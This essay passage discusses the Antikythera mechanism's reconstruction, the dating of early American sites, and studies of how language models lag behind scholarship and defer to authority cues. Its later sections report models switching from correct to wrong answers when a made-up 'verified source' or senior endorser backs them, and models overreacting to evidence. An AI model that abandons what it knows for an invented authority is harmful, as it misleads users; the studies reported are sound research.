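Since 254 is twice the prime 127, a designer who wants this exact ratio needs a gear with 127 teeth or a multiple of that. Counting teeth on corroded gears involves some judgement, but an inscription on the back cover also supports the ratio by mentioning both the 19-year period and a spiral with 235 divisions.

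Price made other mistakes. He saw two gears in Fragment D, where later researchers found one gear on a split axle. He also dated the device to about 80 BCE, partly from the position of the calendar ring, a method Jones calls inconclusive. He suspected that lost gears had moved pointers for the planets, but did not try to reconstruct them.

In 2005 the Antikythera Mechanism Research Project, a group of historians, astronomers and imaging specialists, scanned the fragments with X-ray tomography, which produces a three-dimensional picture of an object's interior. Tony Freeth and colleagues published the main results in *Nature* in 2006 and 2008. In the first paper, they identified the eclipse dial and explained how the device reproduced the Moon's changing speed. A pin on one gear pushes a slot in another that turns on a slightly different centre, so the second gear alternately runs ahead of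 the first and falls behind it, by up to about 6.5 degrees. Both gears are mounted on a wheel with 223 teeth, which the eclipse dial needed anyway because 223 is also prime. In the second paper, they read the month names on the upper spiral, from a calendar of the Corinthian family, and found a small dial for the four-year cycle of athletic festivals, including the Olympics.

Researchers continued to revise details of the reconstruction after its publication in *Nature*. In *Eclipse Prediction on the Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculating Machine* (2014), Freeth reread the eclipse inscriptions and reported "substantial changes to previously published work", some of it his own. He revised the scheme again in 2019. Two studies from 2014 also calculated that the inscribed eclipses run from 205 to 187 BCE. Jones argues that the designer chose a convenient starting point in the past and could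 have made the device later, even as late as the time of the wreck.

### Restoring the planets

Almost all the gearing at the front is missing. Freeth, Higgon and colleagues (2021), in *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism*, proposed a complete reconstruction with rings for the Sun and the five planets known in antiquity. They had good reason to include the planets, because the inscription on the back cover describes them as little spheres. The front cover also preserves the numbers 462 in its passage on Venus and 442 in its passage on Saturn.

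The number for Venus, 462, is practical for gearing. Babylonian astronomers knew that Venus repeats its cycle relative to the Sun about 5 times in 8 years, and more accurately 720 times in 1,151 years. But 1,151 is prime, so the more accurate ratio would require a gear with 1,151 teeth. A third ratio, 289 cycles in 462 years, is nearly the same as that one (1.59862 years per cycle against 1.59861), and small gears can produce it because 289 is 17 × 17 and 462 is 2 × 3 × 7 × 11.

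For Mercury, Mars and Jupiter, the corresponding numbers are lost. The team derived them by assuming that the designer wanted accurate ratios with small factors that let several planets share gears. This assumption is reasonable because the surviving trains share gears, but a designer who cared less about saving gears could have chosen differently. The team assigns the surviving 63-tooth gear in Fragment D to Venus, partly because 63 shares the factors 3 and 7 with 462. No gearing for Mars, Jupiter or Saturn survives. The full model has 69 gears, 34 of them in front of the main drive wheel. It also has a pointer for the points where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's, though the team acknowledges that there is no direct physical evidence for this pointer. Freeth and colleagues write that they cannot claim to have made a replica.

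*Scientific Reports* published the model after peer review, but other researchers have interpreted the same holes in the main wheel differently. *Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism?* (2024) asks whether the device was a planetarium at all, and restores four gears that drive a small dial. The dial would have told the user when to move the calendar ring on by a day, which was necessary every four years because the Egyptian year had no leap day. The idea came partly from the team's working models, whose users kept forgetting to move the ring. However, anyone proposing a version without planets has to explain why the inscriptions describe them.

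### Counting the holes in a broken ring

The calendar ring sat in a channel above a circle of small holes, so that a user could peg it in different positions. Researchers long assumed there were 365 holes, one for each day of the Egyptian year. In *Antikythera Mechanism*, Budiselic, Thoeni and colleagues (2020) argued instead for 354, the number of days in twelve lunar months.

Only 81 holes survive, in eight sections that have shifted slightly. Researchers can estimate the original number from the distance between neighbouring holes and the radius of the full circle, which they infer from the curve of the surviving arc. With a radius of 77.3 millimetres, 354 holes would be 1.373 millimetres apart and 365 holes 1.331. The difference of about 0.04 millimetres is smaller than the usual error in placing a single hole, but it adds up to about 1.5 millimetres over the 36 gaps in the longest unbroken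 section, which has 37 holes. The radius is harder to determine because a short arc fits circles of slightly different sizes. An error in the radius changes the estimated count, since a larger circle holds more holes at the same spacing.

The first analysis gave a 99 percent confidence interval of 346.8 to 367.2 holes, which includes 365. Woan and Bayley (2024) reanalysed the same measurements in *An improved calendar ring hole-count for the Antikythera mechanism*. They left out two sections with only one hole each and allowed each of the other six to have shifted in two directions and rotated. These shifts and rotations gave 18 unknowns, and the number of holes, the radius and two sizes of error added four more.

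Woan and Bayley needed two error sizes because the holes stray only 0.028 millimetres from the circle but 0.129 millimetres along it. The maker may have scribed a circle with dividers and punched the holes in the groove, which would keep them on the line but leave each gap to be measured separately. Separating the two errors made the estimate about three times as precise. The estimate was 355.2 holes, with a 99 percent probability that the true number lies between 351.6 and 358.9 if the assumptions hold. They then repeated the calculation without the shortest sections or the holes next to breaks, which damage might have moved.

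| Holes in the full ring | Probability, six sections | Probability, reduced data |
|---|---|---|
| 353 | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| 354 | 19.2% | 27.1% |
| 355 | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| 356 | 24.8% | 11.7% |
| 360 | 0.08% | 0.01% |

With all six sections included, the likelihood ratio favors 354 holes over 360 by about 229 to 1, but 355 and 356 are both more probable than 354 on the same data. The holes therefore point to a count in the mid-350s, and the case for exactly 354 also relies on the length of the lunar year. Smithsonian Magazine's *Gravitational Wave Scientists Are Unraveling the Mysteries* reported that the two researchers argued for 354 holes, but the researchers wrote that they could not settle on a particular whole number.

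The evidence against 365 holes is even stronger. The same bell curve makes 354 about 30 billion times as probable as 365, but that ratio is unreliable because the chance that one of the assumptions is wrong is far greater than one in 30 billion. The maker may have spaced the holes differently in the lost part of the ring, or the X-ray images may hide a break. Both analyses also depend on one set of measurements. The ring has Egyptian month names on it, which would be odd on a lunar calendar.

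On the other hand, a lower count would help explain the width of Libra, one of the twelve zodiac signs. Jones noticed that it spans just over 29 of the ring's day marks, whereas a twelfth of 365 is 30.4. He suggested that the maker had deliberately divided the zodiac unevenly. If the ring had 354 marks, a twelfth would be 29.5, which would leave a much smaller discrepancy to explain.

### Would the gears have turned?

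*Reconstructing the lost eclipse events of the Saros spiral* (2022) criticizes computer reconstructions for assuming a perfect machine. The real gears had triangular teeth, which make the driven gear speed up and slow down slightly, and the maker spaced them unevenly. Mike Edmunds, a member of the tomography team, had measured the unevenness in the scans.

*The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism* (Szigety and Arenas, 2025) simulated both problems together. Perfectly made triangular teeth had little effect on the mechanism, but when the simulation included the errors Edmunds had measured, it jammed in 90 percent of 30 runs. The eclipse train ran for an average of 121 days before stopping, and the Moon's train for 129. A jam anywhere stops the whole mechanism because all the gears share the same input.

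Either the device never worked, or its original errors were smaller than the measured ones. Szigety and Arenas favour the second explanation, since 2,000 years of corrosion could have deformed the gears and the scans may not show the tips of the teeth precisely. Their figures also depend on guesses, such as how much clearance the teeth had and how far off-centre the axles were.

The mechanism could have run and still been inaccurate. With the largest errors that the simulated gears could tolerate, the Moon's pointer was typically off by 9.5 degrees, more than the 6.5 degrees of variation that the pin and slot were meant to produce. The eclipse pointer was much more accurate, with a typical error of under half a degree on a spiral where each month takes up more than 6 degrees. Edmunds had already concluded that the mechanism was mainly an educational display.

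*Reconstructing the Antikythera Mechanism's Central Front dial parts* (2025) examines how the maker divided and positioned the zodiac ring. In October 2026, the popular website Ancient Origins published a fact check, *30 Surviving Gears Show the Antikythera Mechanism Was an Ancient Analog Computer*, which rated the lunar calendar ring "Established" and the gearing for all five planets "Unverified". The rating for the planetary gearing is fair, but "Established" overstates the evidence for the lunar calendar ring.

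| Claim | Where researchers published it | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moon's train gives 254 circuits in 19 years | Price's 1974 study | Established |
| Lower back dial predicts eclipses | *Nature*, 2006 | Established, though details keep changing |
| Upper back dial has a Corinthian calendar | *Nature*, 2008 | Established |
| Front displayed the planets | Several studies, from inscriptions | Widely accepted, with some dissent |
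| Particular gears for each planet | *Scientific Reports*, 2021 | Proposal |
| Calendar ring had 354 holes | *Horological Journal*, 2020 and 2024 | Mid-350s well supported, exact number open |
| Date of construction | Several journals | Disputed, roughly 205 to 60 BCE |
| Accuracy in use | Edmunds's studies and a 2025 preprint | Disputed |

### "Too advanced for the Greeks"

Writers on ancient aliens and lost civilizations often call the mechanism an "out-of-place artefact", an object supposedly too advanced for the society that left it and therefore made by someone else. Price unintentionally encouraged this argument by comparing the discovery to finding an atomic bomb in a pyramid.

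Jones discusses a less exotic group who think the device is modern. After Price announced his early results at the end of 1958, a retired professor of German named Karl Mohr suggested that it was a schoolroom planetarium that had fallen from a passing ship onto the wreck. Two later authors date the device to the sixteenth or seventeenth century. According to Jones, all these theories assume that the Greeks could not have built such a thing.

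The premise is weak. Greek and Roman writers mention similar devices from the first century BCE on, and Cicero describes one that he credits to Archimedes. The mechanism also has the limitations of its time. Its inscriptions list the planets in an Earth-centred order, and its designer apparently treated the Saros cycle as exact, although it is not and better values existed. A more advanced civilization would have had no reason to build in these mistakes. Some of the knowledge behind the mechanism did come from elsewhere, namely Babylon.

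The month names on the upper spiral are even better evidence. Photographs and descriptions place the fragments in the Athens museum from May 1902, when no scholar could have compiled the list because many of the relevant inscriptions were unpublished or misread. Three specialists who tried to reconstruct the calendar between 1995 and 2003 all got the order wrong, and two of the twelve names were on no scholar's list until researchers read them in the scans. Yet inscriptions from Taormina in Sicily confirm the relative positions of seven of the months. Whoever engraved the dial therefore knew a local Greek calendar that modern scholars had not yet recovered, which rules out a forger. The calendar also counts against an origin in Atlantis, because its months are those of Corinth's colonies.

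### Neanderthals from the 1960s

Nobody appears to have tested whether language models' answers reflect current research on the mechanism. The closest evidence on how far such answers lag behind scholarship comes from Matthew Magnani and Jon Clindaniel's Neanderthal study, *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*. Neanderthals suit this kind of test because scholars' picture of them has changed so much, from stooped brutes to skilled toolmakers.

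The two researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for text and DALL-E 3 for images, and archived the results in May 2024. They collected 100 answers to the prompt "describe a day in the life of a neandertal in one paragraph", and another 100 after adding a sentence telling the model that it was an expert on Neanderthal behaviour. The image prompts were similar, again with and without a request for expert knowledge. DALL-E 3 normally rewrites prompts to add detail, so the researchers ran each version both with rewriting and with an instruction not to rewrite, which produced 400 images in total.

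For comparison, the researchers took 2,063 abstracts of scholarly articles from 1923 to 2023. A program called CLIP converted every image, text and abstract into a list of 512 numbers, with similar content getting similar numbers. The researchers then found the 20 years whose abstracts were closest to each kind of output and averaged those years. The average was in the early 1960s for the texts and in the late 1980s and early 1990s for the images. The average for DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts was in the early 1970s, and rewriting the plain prompt moved the average for its images from 1987 to 1986.

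Asking for expertise helped somewhat. When the researchers sorted the abstracts into topics, 82 percent of the plain texts fit none of them, compared with 51 percent of the "expert" ones. The expert texts also mentioned plant food, open-air shelters and child-rearing more often. In the images, the expert prompt with rewriting produced faces that were less ape-like and bodies with less hair. But the expert texts still resembled research from decades ago, and the images generally combined outdated depictions of bodies with far too modern objects, including thatched roofs, glass vessels and metal tools.

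Magnani and Clindaniel suggest that paywalls are partly responsible. If AI companies have more trouble collecting recent research, models will learn more from older or free material. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and OpenAI does not disclose its training data. In their own collection, complete articles were most plentiful from before 1928, where copyright had expired, and from after open access spread in the 2000s. Articles from the 1960s were among the harder ones to obtain.

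The dates need careful interpretation, because an average of the 20 closest years can fall in the 1960s even if most of those years are in the 1930s and the 1990s. Output that resembled no period would average near the middle of the century covered, perhaps the late 1970s, and the texts are older than that while the images are newer. Style may also affect the dates, since a simple story about a Neanderthal's day contains no genetics and will look unlike a recent abstract however much its author knows. The researchers did not ask archaeologists to write the same paragraph, and some of theirs might also have been dated to the 1960s. The glass and metal in the images are clearer evidence of a problem, because they are wrong for any decade of scholarship.

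The study's findings come from two models that OpenAI has since replaced several times, although The Debrief attributed the results to generative AI systems in general. Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. Spennemann's repeat test found far fewer fabricated references in newer models, so descriptions of Neanderthals may have improved too. Nobody seems to have repeated the Neanderthal study, but a writer on longform.social tried the image task informally after the paper appeared. The unnamed model correctly identified mistakes in its first picture, such as metal spear points, then repeated them in later ones. One person's attempt is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model may be able to state current knowledge without using it by default.

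The number of holes in the calendar ring would be a good test of whether a language model lags behind the research. A model that relied on older text would answer 365, and one that relied on recent headlines would answer 354 without qualification. A well-informed answer would put the number in the mid-350s, explain why 354 is attractive and mention the Egyptian month names. Web search might not be enough to produce that answer, since it can also return the fact check that calls the matter established.

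An experimenter could test whether a model is reading the data or relying on memory by presenting the probabilities for the six sections as measurements of a ring from an invented device, and asking the model which number of holes is most likely. The correct answer is 355. A model that answered 354 would probably be remembering the Antikythera mechanism.

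## When people first reached the Americas

Archaeologists argued for decades over when people first reached the Americas, and in 2026 they reopened part of the dispute. The scholars who reinterpreted the Jupiter tablets and the Antikythera mechanism also had to correct their colleagues, but without a decades-long dispute. The debate over the Americas is a good test of how language models defer to expert consensus, because the experts have been wrong about some early sites and right about many others.

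From the middle of the twentieth century until the 1990s, most archaeologists thought that the Clovis people were the first people in the Americas. Clovis hunters made large stone spear points with a groove at the base, which appeared across much of North America about 13,000 years ago. Excavators had found nothing older that survived scrutiny. The geography also seemed to fit, because as the two ice sheets that had covered most of Canada melted, a corridor opened between them through which people could have walked south from Alaska.

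Clovis-first was a reasonable conclusion, but it made archaeologists hard to persuade. People kept reporting older sites, and critics objected, usually correctly, that a layer was disturbed, a sample was contaminated or a river could have made the "tool". After enough claims had failed, a specialist could dismiss the next one with little effort and expect to be right.

### Monte Verde and its date

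Tom Dillehay of Vanderbilt University has studied Monte Verde, a creekside site in southern Chile, since the 1970s. A layer of peat kept out oxygen and preserved things that normally rot, including wooden tools, the remains of huts, potatoes, seaweed and pieces of animal flesh. Radiocarbon dates put the camp at about 14,500 years ago. Dunham (2026) explains in *Researchers defend older age of key archaeological site in Chile* that this makes it more than 1,500 years older than the Clovis sites, which lie thousands of miles to the north.

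Few specialists accepted the date for Monte Verde until 1997, when a group of outside researchers visited the site and agreed with it. Dillehay published his second large volume on the site that year, so more evidence was available by then. Even so, if the date is right, anyone who deferred to the majority in 1990 was wrong. Many researchers later favoured a route down the Pacific coast, because the inland corridor was not yet passable 14,500 years ago.

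In March 2026, Surovell and colleagues argued in *A mid-Holocene age for Monte Verde challenges the timeline of human colonization*, published in *Science*, that the site is between 4,200 and 8,200 years old. They described their work as the first independent investigation in nearly 50 years. They studied exposed banks along the creek rather than digging at the original site, and reported finding ash from an eruption 11,000 years ago. According to Live Science's *Monte Verde, one of the earliest Indigenous sites in South America*, they argue that the creek cut its channel after the ash fell, so people who camped on the low ground beside it must have come later still. On this account, the radiocarbon dates are correct for the wood, but water carried that Ice Age wood onto a much younger campsite.

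Other specialists objected within weeks. In *Geoarchaeological Assessment of the Suggested Middle Holocene Age for Monte Verde II*, a letter on the journal's website, Waters, Halligan and colleagues (2026) argued against Surovell using his own data. His team had also recorded the ash on a lower terrace, so the creek must have cut down to that level before the eruption. Sand from the base of an even lower terrace gave ages of about 18,100 and 14,300 years. The site also held more than 400 animal fossils, yet Surovell's team reported none in the deposit that the creek supposedly eroded. In a separate letter, Dillehay and 17 co-signatories reported that chewed seaweed from the site dates to between 14,200 and 14,300 years ago, and argued that such fragile wads would have fallen apart in a flood. They also think that two of the three layers Surovell's team identified as ash are a fungal deposit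 and a band of iron-rich beads.

These are serious objections, although Dillehay has 50 years of work to defend. By the end of August, two groups had published fuller critiques in the journal *PaleoAmerica*. Surovell told Dunham that he had seen no criticism that undermined his central conclusions, and asked for more work by independent researchers. Ben Potter, an archaeologist outside the team, spoke more favourably of the study to The Debrief. According to the Archaeology Podcast Network's *Monte Verde and the First Americans*, Surovell could do the work only because Monte Verde is a national monument with exposures open to the public, whereas the original excavators still control many other contentious sites. Most of the published replies support the older date, but no new team appears to have repeated the fieldwork.

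The archaeologist David Meltzer and five co-authors argued, in a letter posted alongside the one from Waters and colleagues, that a younger date for Monte Verde would not revive the Clovis-first theory. Other evidence against the theory does not depend on that site. Genetic studies suggest that the northern and southern branches of Native Americans separated about 15,700 years ago, probably south of the ice. Ancient human DNA from faeces in the Paisley Caves in Oregon is about 14,600 years old. In the middle of the inland corridor, traces of bison and other large animals appear only in sediments younger than about 12,600 years, so Clovis people would have found little to eat on the way.

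### Footprints in an old lake bed

In 2021, Matthew Bennett and colleagues reported in *Science* that people had left footprints beside a lake at White Sands, New Mexico, between 21,000 and 23,000 years ago. The team had radiocarbon-dated seeds of spiral ditchgrass from layers above and below the tracks. Critics accept that the footprints are human but dispute their age.

Critics objected that ditchgrass grows underwater. Land plants take their carbon from the air, but a water plant can also absorb carbon that has dissolved out of ancient rock. Such carbon has lost all its radioactive carbon-14, so a plant that contains it looks older than it is. Carbon-14 halves every 5,730 years, which gives a rough formula for the error:

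> extra years = 5,730 × log₂(1 / (1 − share of old carbon))

If half the carbon in a seed were ancient, the seed would look 5,730 years too old. For seeds from 16,000 years ago to look 23,000 years old, about 57 percent of their carbon would have to be ancient. That is a large share, but desert lakes can hold a great deal of old carbon, so the objection was a good one.

The team answered it in 2023 with two other methods. They dated pollen from pine, spruce and fir, trees that take their carbon from the air. They also used luminescence, a carbon-free method that measures how long ago quartz grains last saw sunlight. *Empreintes de pas aux Amériques il y a 21 000 ans* (Christian, 2023), an article on the French website Hominides, gives the combined result as 21,000 to 23,000 years. In 2025 a group led by Vance Holliday of the University of Arizona used other laboratories to date mud from the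 old lake and its wetlands, and got 20,700 to 22,400 years.

In October 2026, the University of Arizona's *Footprints in the (white) sand* reported that more precise radiocarbon dating supports an age of about 23,000 years for the footprints. *White Sands Footprints* (2026), an article on Anthropology.net, describes a trench with human tracks in 20 layers, which span about 1,800 years. Nearly half of the 152 footprints that researchers measured are the size a six-year-old would leave.

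Some doubts remain. Holliday and the leaders of the 2023 study were all co-authors of the 2021 paper, so the later work is less independent than the different methods suggest. Nobody has found tools or hearths with the tracks. The genetic evidence against Clovis-first also fits poorly with the tracks' proposed age, because it puts the ancestors of Native Americans in Siberia between 25,000 and 20,000 years ago. The people at White Sands may have belonged to a group that left no descendants.

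Some specialists question one early date and defend another. David Madsen and Loren Davis published the objection about old carbon at White Sands in 2022, and in 2026 both signed letters defending the older date for Monte Verde.

### A mastodon in San Diego

In 2017, Steven Holen and colleagues made the far bolder claim in *Nature* that people had smashed mastodon bones near San Diego about 130,000 years ago. Road builders had exposed the site, known as Cerutti Mastodon, in 1992. The bones had the kind of spiral fractures that form when something strikes fresh bone, and the team interpreted large stones found beside them as hammers and anvils.

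The paper passed peer review at a leading journal, but most archaeologists reject its conclusion. They accept that the bones may well be 130,000 years old but doubt that people broke them, because construction machinery or natural pressure could have done so and the site has no flaked stone tools. The next good evidence of people in the Americas is also more than 100,000 years younger.

Human presence at White Sands is certain and the date was in question, so each new dating result was direct evidence for or against the claim. At Cerutti Mastodon, the evidence for the date is stronger than the evidence that humans were involved, and further confirmation of the date would not make human involvement any more likely.

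### Working the odds

The likelihood ratios below are invented, but they show how a reader might combine the White Sands dates. The claim is that the tracks are more than 20,000 years old, and the rival claim is that they are less than 16,000. A sceptic who remembers the failed sites might give the first claim a 1 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 99.

Each ratio depends on how easily the method could return such an old age if the tracks were young. Old carbon could quite easily mislead anyone who dates the seeds, so they get a ratio of 3. The mud gets 3 for the same reason. Pollen and luminescence are harder to fool and get 10 each. If the four methods fail independently, the ratios multiply:

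> odds = 1/99 × 3 × 10 × 10 × 3 = 900/99 ≈ 9 to 1

The sceptic should now be about 90 percent confident. But this assumes the seeds and the mud are independent evidence, when the same lake water could have made both misleading. If the mud adds no evidence beyond the seeds, the combined ratio falls from 900 to 300 and the sceptic's confidence falls to 75 percent.

A fault that affected the whole site would matter far more. Suppose that floods covered young tracks with old sediment, which carried old seeds, old pollen and old quartz with it. All four methods would then agree and all four would mislead. If *f* is the probability of such a fault when the tracks are young, then:

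> combined ratio = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / 300)

The table gives the result for the sceptic and for someone who starts at 10 percent, perhaps because she already accepts Monte Verde.

| Assumption about errors | Combined ratio | Confidence from 1% | Confidence from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four methods independent | 900 | 90% | 99% |
| Seeds and mud count once | 300 | 75% | 97% |
| Same, with a 2% chance of a site-wide fault | 43 | 30% | 83% |
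| Same, with a 5% chance of a site-wide fault | 19 | 16% | 68% |

If the chance of a site-wide fault is 2 percent, the ratio can never exceed 50, however many methods agree. A fifth date from the same trench would therefore add very little, while tracks of the same age in another lake basin, dated by a different team, would add a lot. Two competent archaeologists can read the same papers and disagree just because they assume different chances of a shared fault, which no laboratory can measure.

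For the Cerutti Mastodon site, a generous reader might start with prior odds of 1 to 10,000 and give the broken bones and stones a likelihood ratio of 5. The uranium date gets a ratio of about 1, since machinery could break old bones as easily as people could. The resulting odds are roughly 1 to 2,000.

### When deference is the better bet

A non-specialist has good reason to side with the majority of experts on such questions. Suppose that experts reject 20 claims about early settlement and that two of them are sound. Someone who always agrees with the experts is right about 18 claims, while someone who weighs the evidence personally and errs one time in five is right about only 16. More than two thirds of the claims the second person accepts will also be unsound, because 18 of the original 20 were.

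Deferring to experts is therefore better whenever the experts make fewer mistakes than the person who might second-guess them. Most people would make many more mistakes than experts would, because they can't tell volcanic ash from a fungal deposit and rarely know which objections a confident writer has left out. Deference protects them from mistakes about claims like Cerutti Mastodon.

But the person who deferred gave all 20 claims the same low rating, so the discrimination gap within that group is zero, and her ratings could not have helped anyone find the two sound revisions. That is reasonable for a tourist, but it is a poor result for a system that researchers might use to decide which claims deserve a closer look.

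Deference also gives little guidance when experts disagree. A model could count the signatures on the letters about Monte Verde, but it would count Davis twice, because he signed two. A better policy would start from expert opinion, then adjust for evidence that the experts had not yet seen. A model following this policy would have doubted the footprints in 2021 and doubted them much less in 2023, without waiting for a new majority to form.

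A language model without web search also can't look up whether a professor exists or what other professors think, as a person usually can. It has only a sentence that mentions an authority, and anybody can write that sentence. Several groups have tested how models respond to such sentences, though none used claims about archaeology.

### A note from a verified source

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, a study from September, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave eight models trivia questions. Each question came in three versions: one with no hint, one with a note that a verified source endorsed the right answer, and one with the same note endorsing a wrong answer. They counted how often each model switched from the right answer, given without a hint, to the wrong answer endorsed in the note.

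| Model | Right answers lost to the note |
|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% |

The note included no title, author or reason. Weaker wording had less effect on the five models for which the researchers varied it, so these models were reacting to how authoritative the note sounded, not just to the presence of a suggestion. Gemini-3.1-Pro shows that a capable model need not behave this way, although the researchers could extract a usable answer from only about 77 percent of its responses.

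Kumar and Chopra also attributed the same wrong answers to a user who claimed to be a domain expert. With Grok-4.20, the verified source raised the share of wrong answers by 79.6 percentage points, and the user raised it by 0.8. With GPT-5.4, the source raised it by 34.5 points, and the user lowered it by 3.1. A test that measured only agreement with users would have missed both models' deference to the verified source.

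To test whether the two kinds of compliance have separate causes, the researchers compared the open models' internal activity with and without each kind of note, then subtracted the resulting pattern while the models answered. Subtracting the source pattern from Qwen3.5 reduced its compliance with sources by 69.6 points and with users by 16.8. Subtracting the user pattern reduced them by 10.8 and 41.6 points. In OLMo-3.1, subtracting the source pattern reduced compliance with users about as much as subtracting the user pattern did. Still, a company could train a model to stop flattering users while leaving its compliance with sources largely intact.

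The experiment is ambiguous because a person who writes "according to the verified source, the answer is X" may appear to want X, and a model might give that answer without changing what it otherwise treats as true. Either way, a user who pastes in a press release and asks whether a new site overturns Clovis-first would get the same result.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the subject because its multiple-choice questions included history. The researchers added false claims that most people had chosen a wrong answer, or that an authority supported it. Across five models, the false majority reduced average accuracy on history from 73 to 71 percent. The false authority reduced it from 68 to 51 percent. GPT-4o was unaffected, while a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 61 to 29 percent. The same model's baseline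 differs by as much as 14 points between the two tests, so small changes mean little, but an average fall of 17 points is hard to explain as noise. In these models, at least, a cited authority affected answers much more than a claimed majority did.

### Rank without reasons

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested whether an authority's rank affects how models respond. They gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine, and added one line after each question, such as "A Professor thinks the answer is B", with no argument. The endorser held one of four ranks, which in medicine ran from first-year student to board-certified physician. Endorsers were sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

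Models generally followed senior people more. An eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3 percent of one set of medical questions correctly without help. A wrong answer from a first-year student reduced this by 1.9 points, and a wrong answer from a physician reduced it by 35.6. The model also became more confident in its answers when the physician was wrong. (Oddly, accuracy fell by 12.7 points when the student endorsed the right answer, so the model may have treated the student as a reason to look elsewhere.)

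This bias, as Mammen and colleagues call it, is not obviously a mistake. When the physician was right, the same model gained 38.1 points. On these figures, following the physician improves accuracy if physicians are right more than about 48 percent of the time, and real physicians presumably are. Many of the models were also small and close to guessing on the algebra questions, where a professor's opinion was the best information they had. The results are more troubling when the model can answer correctly without help, as in Kumar and Chopra's test, or when the user can make up the professor.

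### Changing the evidence as well as the source

A model that tracks evidence should distinguish a weak study with a famous name on it from a strong study by somebody unknown. *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, June 2026) varied the source and the strength of the evidence separately. Four models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.3-70B, Grok-3 and GPT-4o) rated 12 health claims on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Each model then wrote a claim that contradicted its own answer, and the researchers showed it this claim with a source and a description of the evidence.

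The four sources ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. The four grades of evidence ranged from an uncontrolled pilot study of 24 people to a replicated randomised trial of 8,200. The researchers tested every combination ten times, collecting 1,920 ratings per model.

They measured persuasion with a quantity they call trust elasticity:

> trust elasticity = shift towards the opposing claim / (source level × evidence level)

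On clearly false claims, such as that 5G signals break human DNA, the average score was close to zero, from 0.02 for Qwen to 0.26 for Llama. Qi and Lerman conclude that models are immune to persuasion on such claims. Their formula makes this conclusion look stronger than it is, because it divides the shift by 16 when the World Health Organization presents a randomised trial, so a two-point shift scores only 0.125. Their appendix reports shifts of one to two points on the clearly false claims when the source was the World Health Organization, so the models were not immune. These shifts may be sensible, since an official statement backed by a large trial ought to move anyone a little.

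The appendix also contains the most useful measure for separating the effect of authority from that of evidence. For the two weakest grades of evidence, Qi and Lerman checked whether a more prestigious source moved the model further than a less prestigious one. Averaged over the 12 claims, this happened in about 75 percent of comparisons for GPT-4o and in 34 to 46 percent for the other three models. GPT-4o was the least persuadable model overall, but when the evidence was weak, it was the model most consistently affected by prestige.

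The paper does not clearly explain when models become more resistant to an opposing claim. Its main text finds no consistent "backfire", meaning a move away from the opposing claim, while its appendix describes strong backfire on several topics. This is probably because the appendix discusses raw movements on the scale. When a model starts by agreeing with a claim, a downward movement is persuasion, but it looks like backfire if the reader forgets the starting position. It is also somewhat artificial to have a Reddit user present a randomised trial of 8,200 people. In archaeology, the source and the evidence are usually even harder to separate, because the people who know a site best are those who excavated it.

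### Moving in the right direction by the wrong amount

The odds calculation requires a model to lower its confidence as well as raise it. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested this with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o in *From Evidence to Belief*. They asked each model questions from science, trivia and arithmetic datasets, giving it no evidence, sound evidence, or one of several kinds of altered evidence, and then asked how confident it was in its answer.

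Sound evidence raised GPT-4o's stated confidence on the science questions from 92.5 to 98.6 percent and, as it should, its accuracy from 73 to 91.5 percent. Conflicting evidence, in which every sentence contradicted the sound version, reduced its confidence to 87.5 percent. GPT-3.5 was less reliable. On arithmetic problems, faulty explanations raised its confidence from 74 to 93 percent while its accuracy fell from 7.8 to 2.3 percent. When Kim and colleagues mixed sound evidence with contradictions of about half of it, GPT-3.5 was as confident on the science questions as it had been with sound evidence alone. The Monte Verde letters also mix evidence with contradictions of it, so a reader should not be nearly certain after reading them.

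The same researchers compared strong and weak versions of evidence for the right answer, such as a reputable source versus an anonymous post, or a controlled experiment versus a casual witness. Both models stated more confidence when the evidence was stronger, but they did not always answer more accurately. OpenAI released both models before mid-2024, so the figures describe an older generation of models.

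In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models in October, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. They built 96,000 cases from published biological data. In each case, a model reads a hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. It then receives up to 16 results from related experiments and states the probability that a direct test supports the hypothesis. The researchers know the result of that test but do not show it to the model.

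The new models could tell better hypotheses from worse ones. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Opus 5 would rate the supported one higher about 75 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6-Sol about 74 percent. Their probabilities were much less useful. Half the hypotheses were true, yet the models usually gave figures well below 50 percent, and by a standard measure of forecasting error they did not do significantly better than answering 50 percent every time. The figures were low partly because most drugs do not affect most genes and nobody had told the models that half the cases were positive. Telling them to start from 50 percent improved the probabilities somewhat but made the ranking worse.

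Igoe and colleagues also measured how much each new result changed a model's confidence. They used decibans, a logarithmic unit in which likelihood ratios add instead of multiplying. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibans, and the combined ratio of 300 for White Sands is about 25. Supporting results generally raised the models' confidence and refuting results lowered it, as they should, but every model moved too far. The worst was the open model Qwen3 without training for the task, which moved about eight times as far as the outcomes justified. The two newer commercial models fell between it and a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained for the task. A model that overreacts by a factor of two would treat evidence worth a ratio of 3 as though it were worth 9. For White Sands, that would cause about as large an error as ignoring a 5 percent chance of a site-wide fault.

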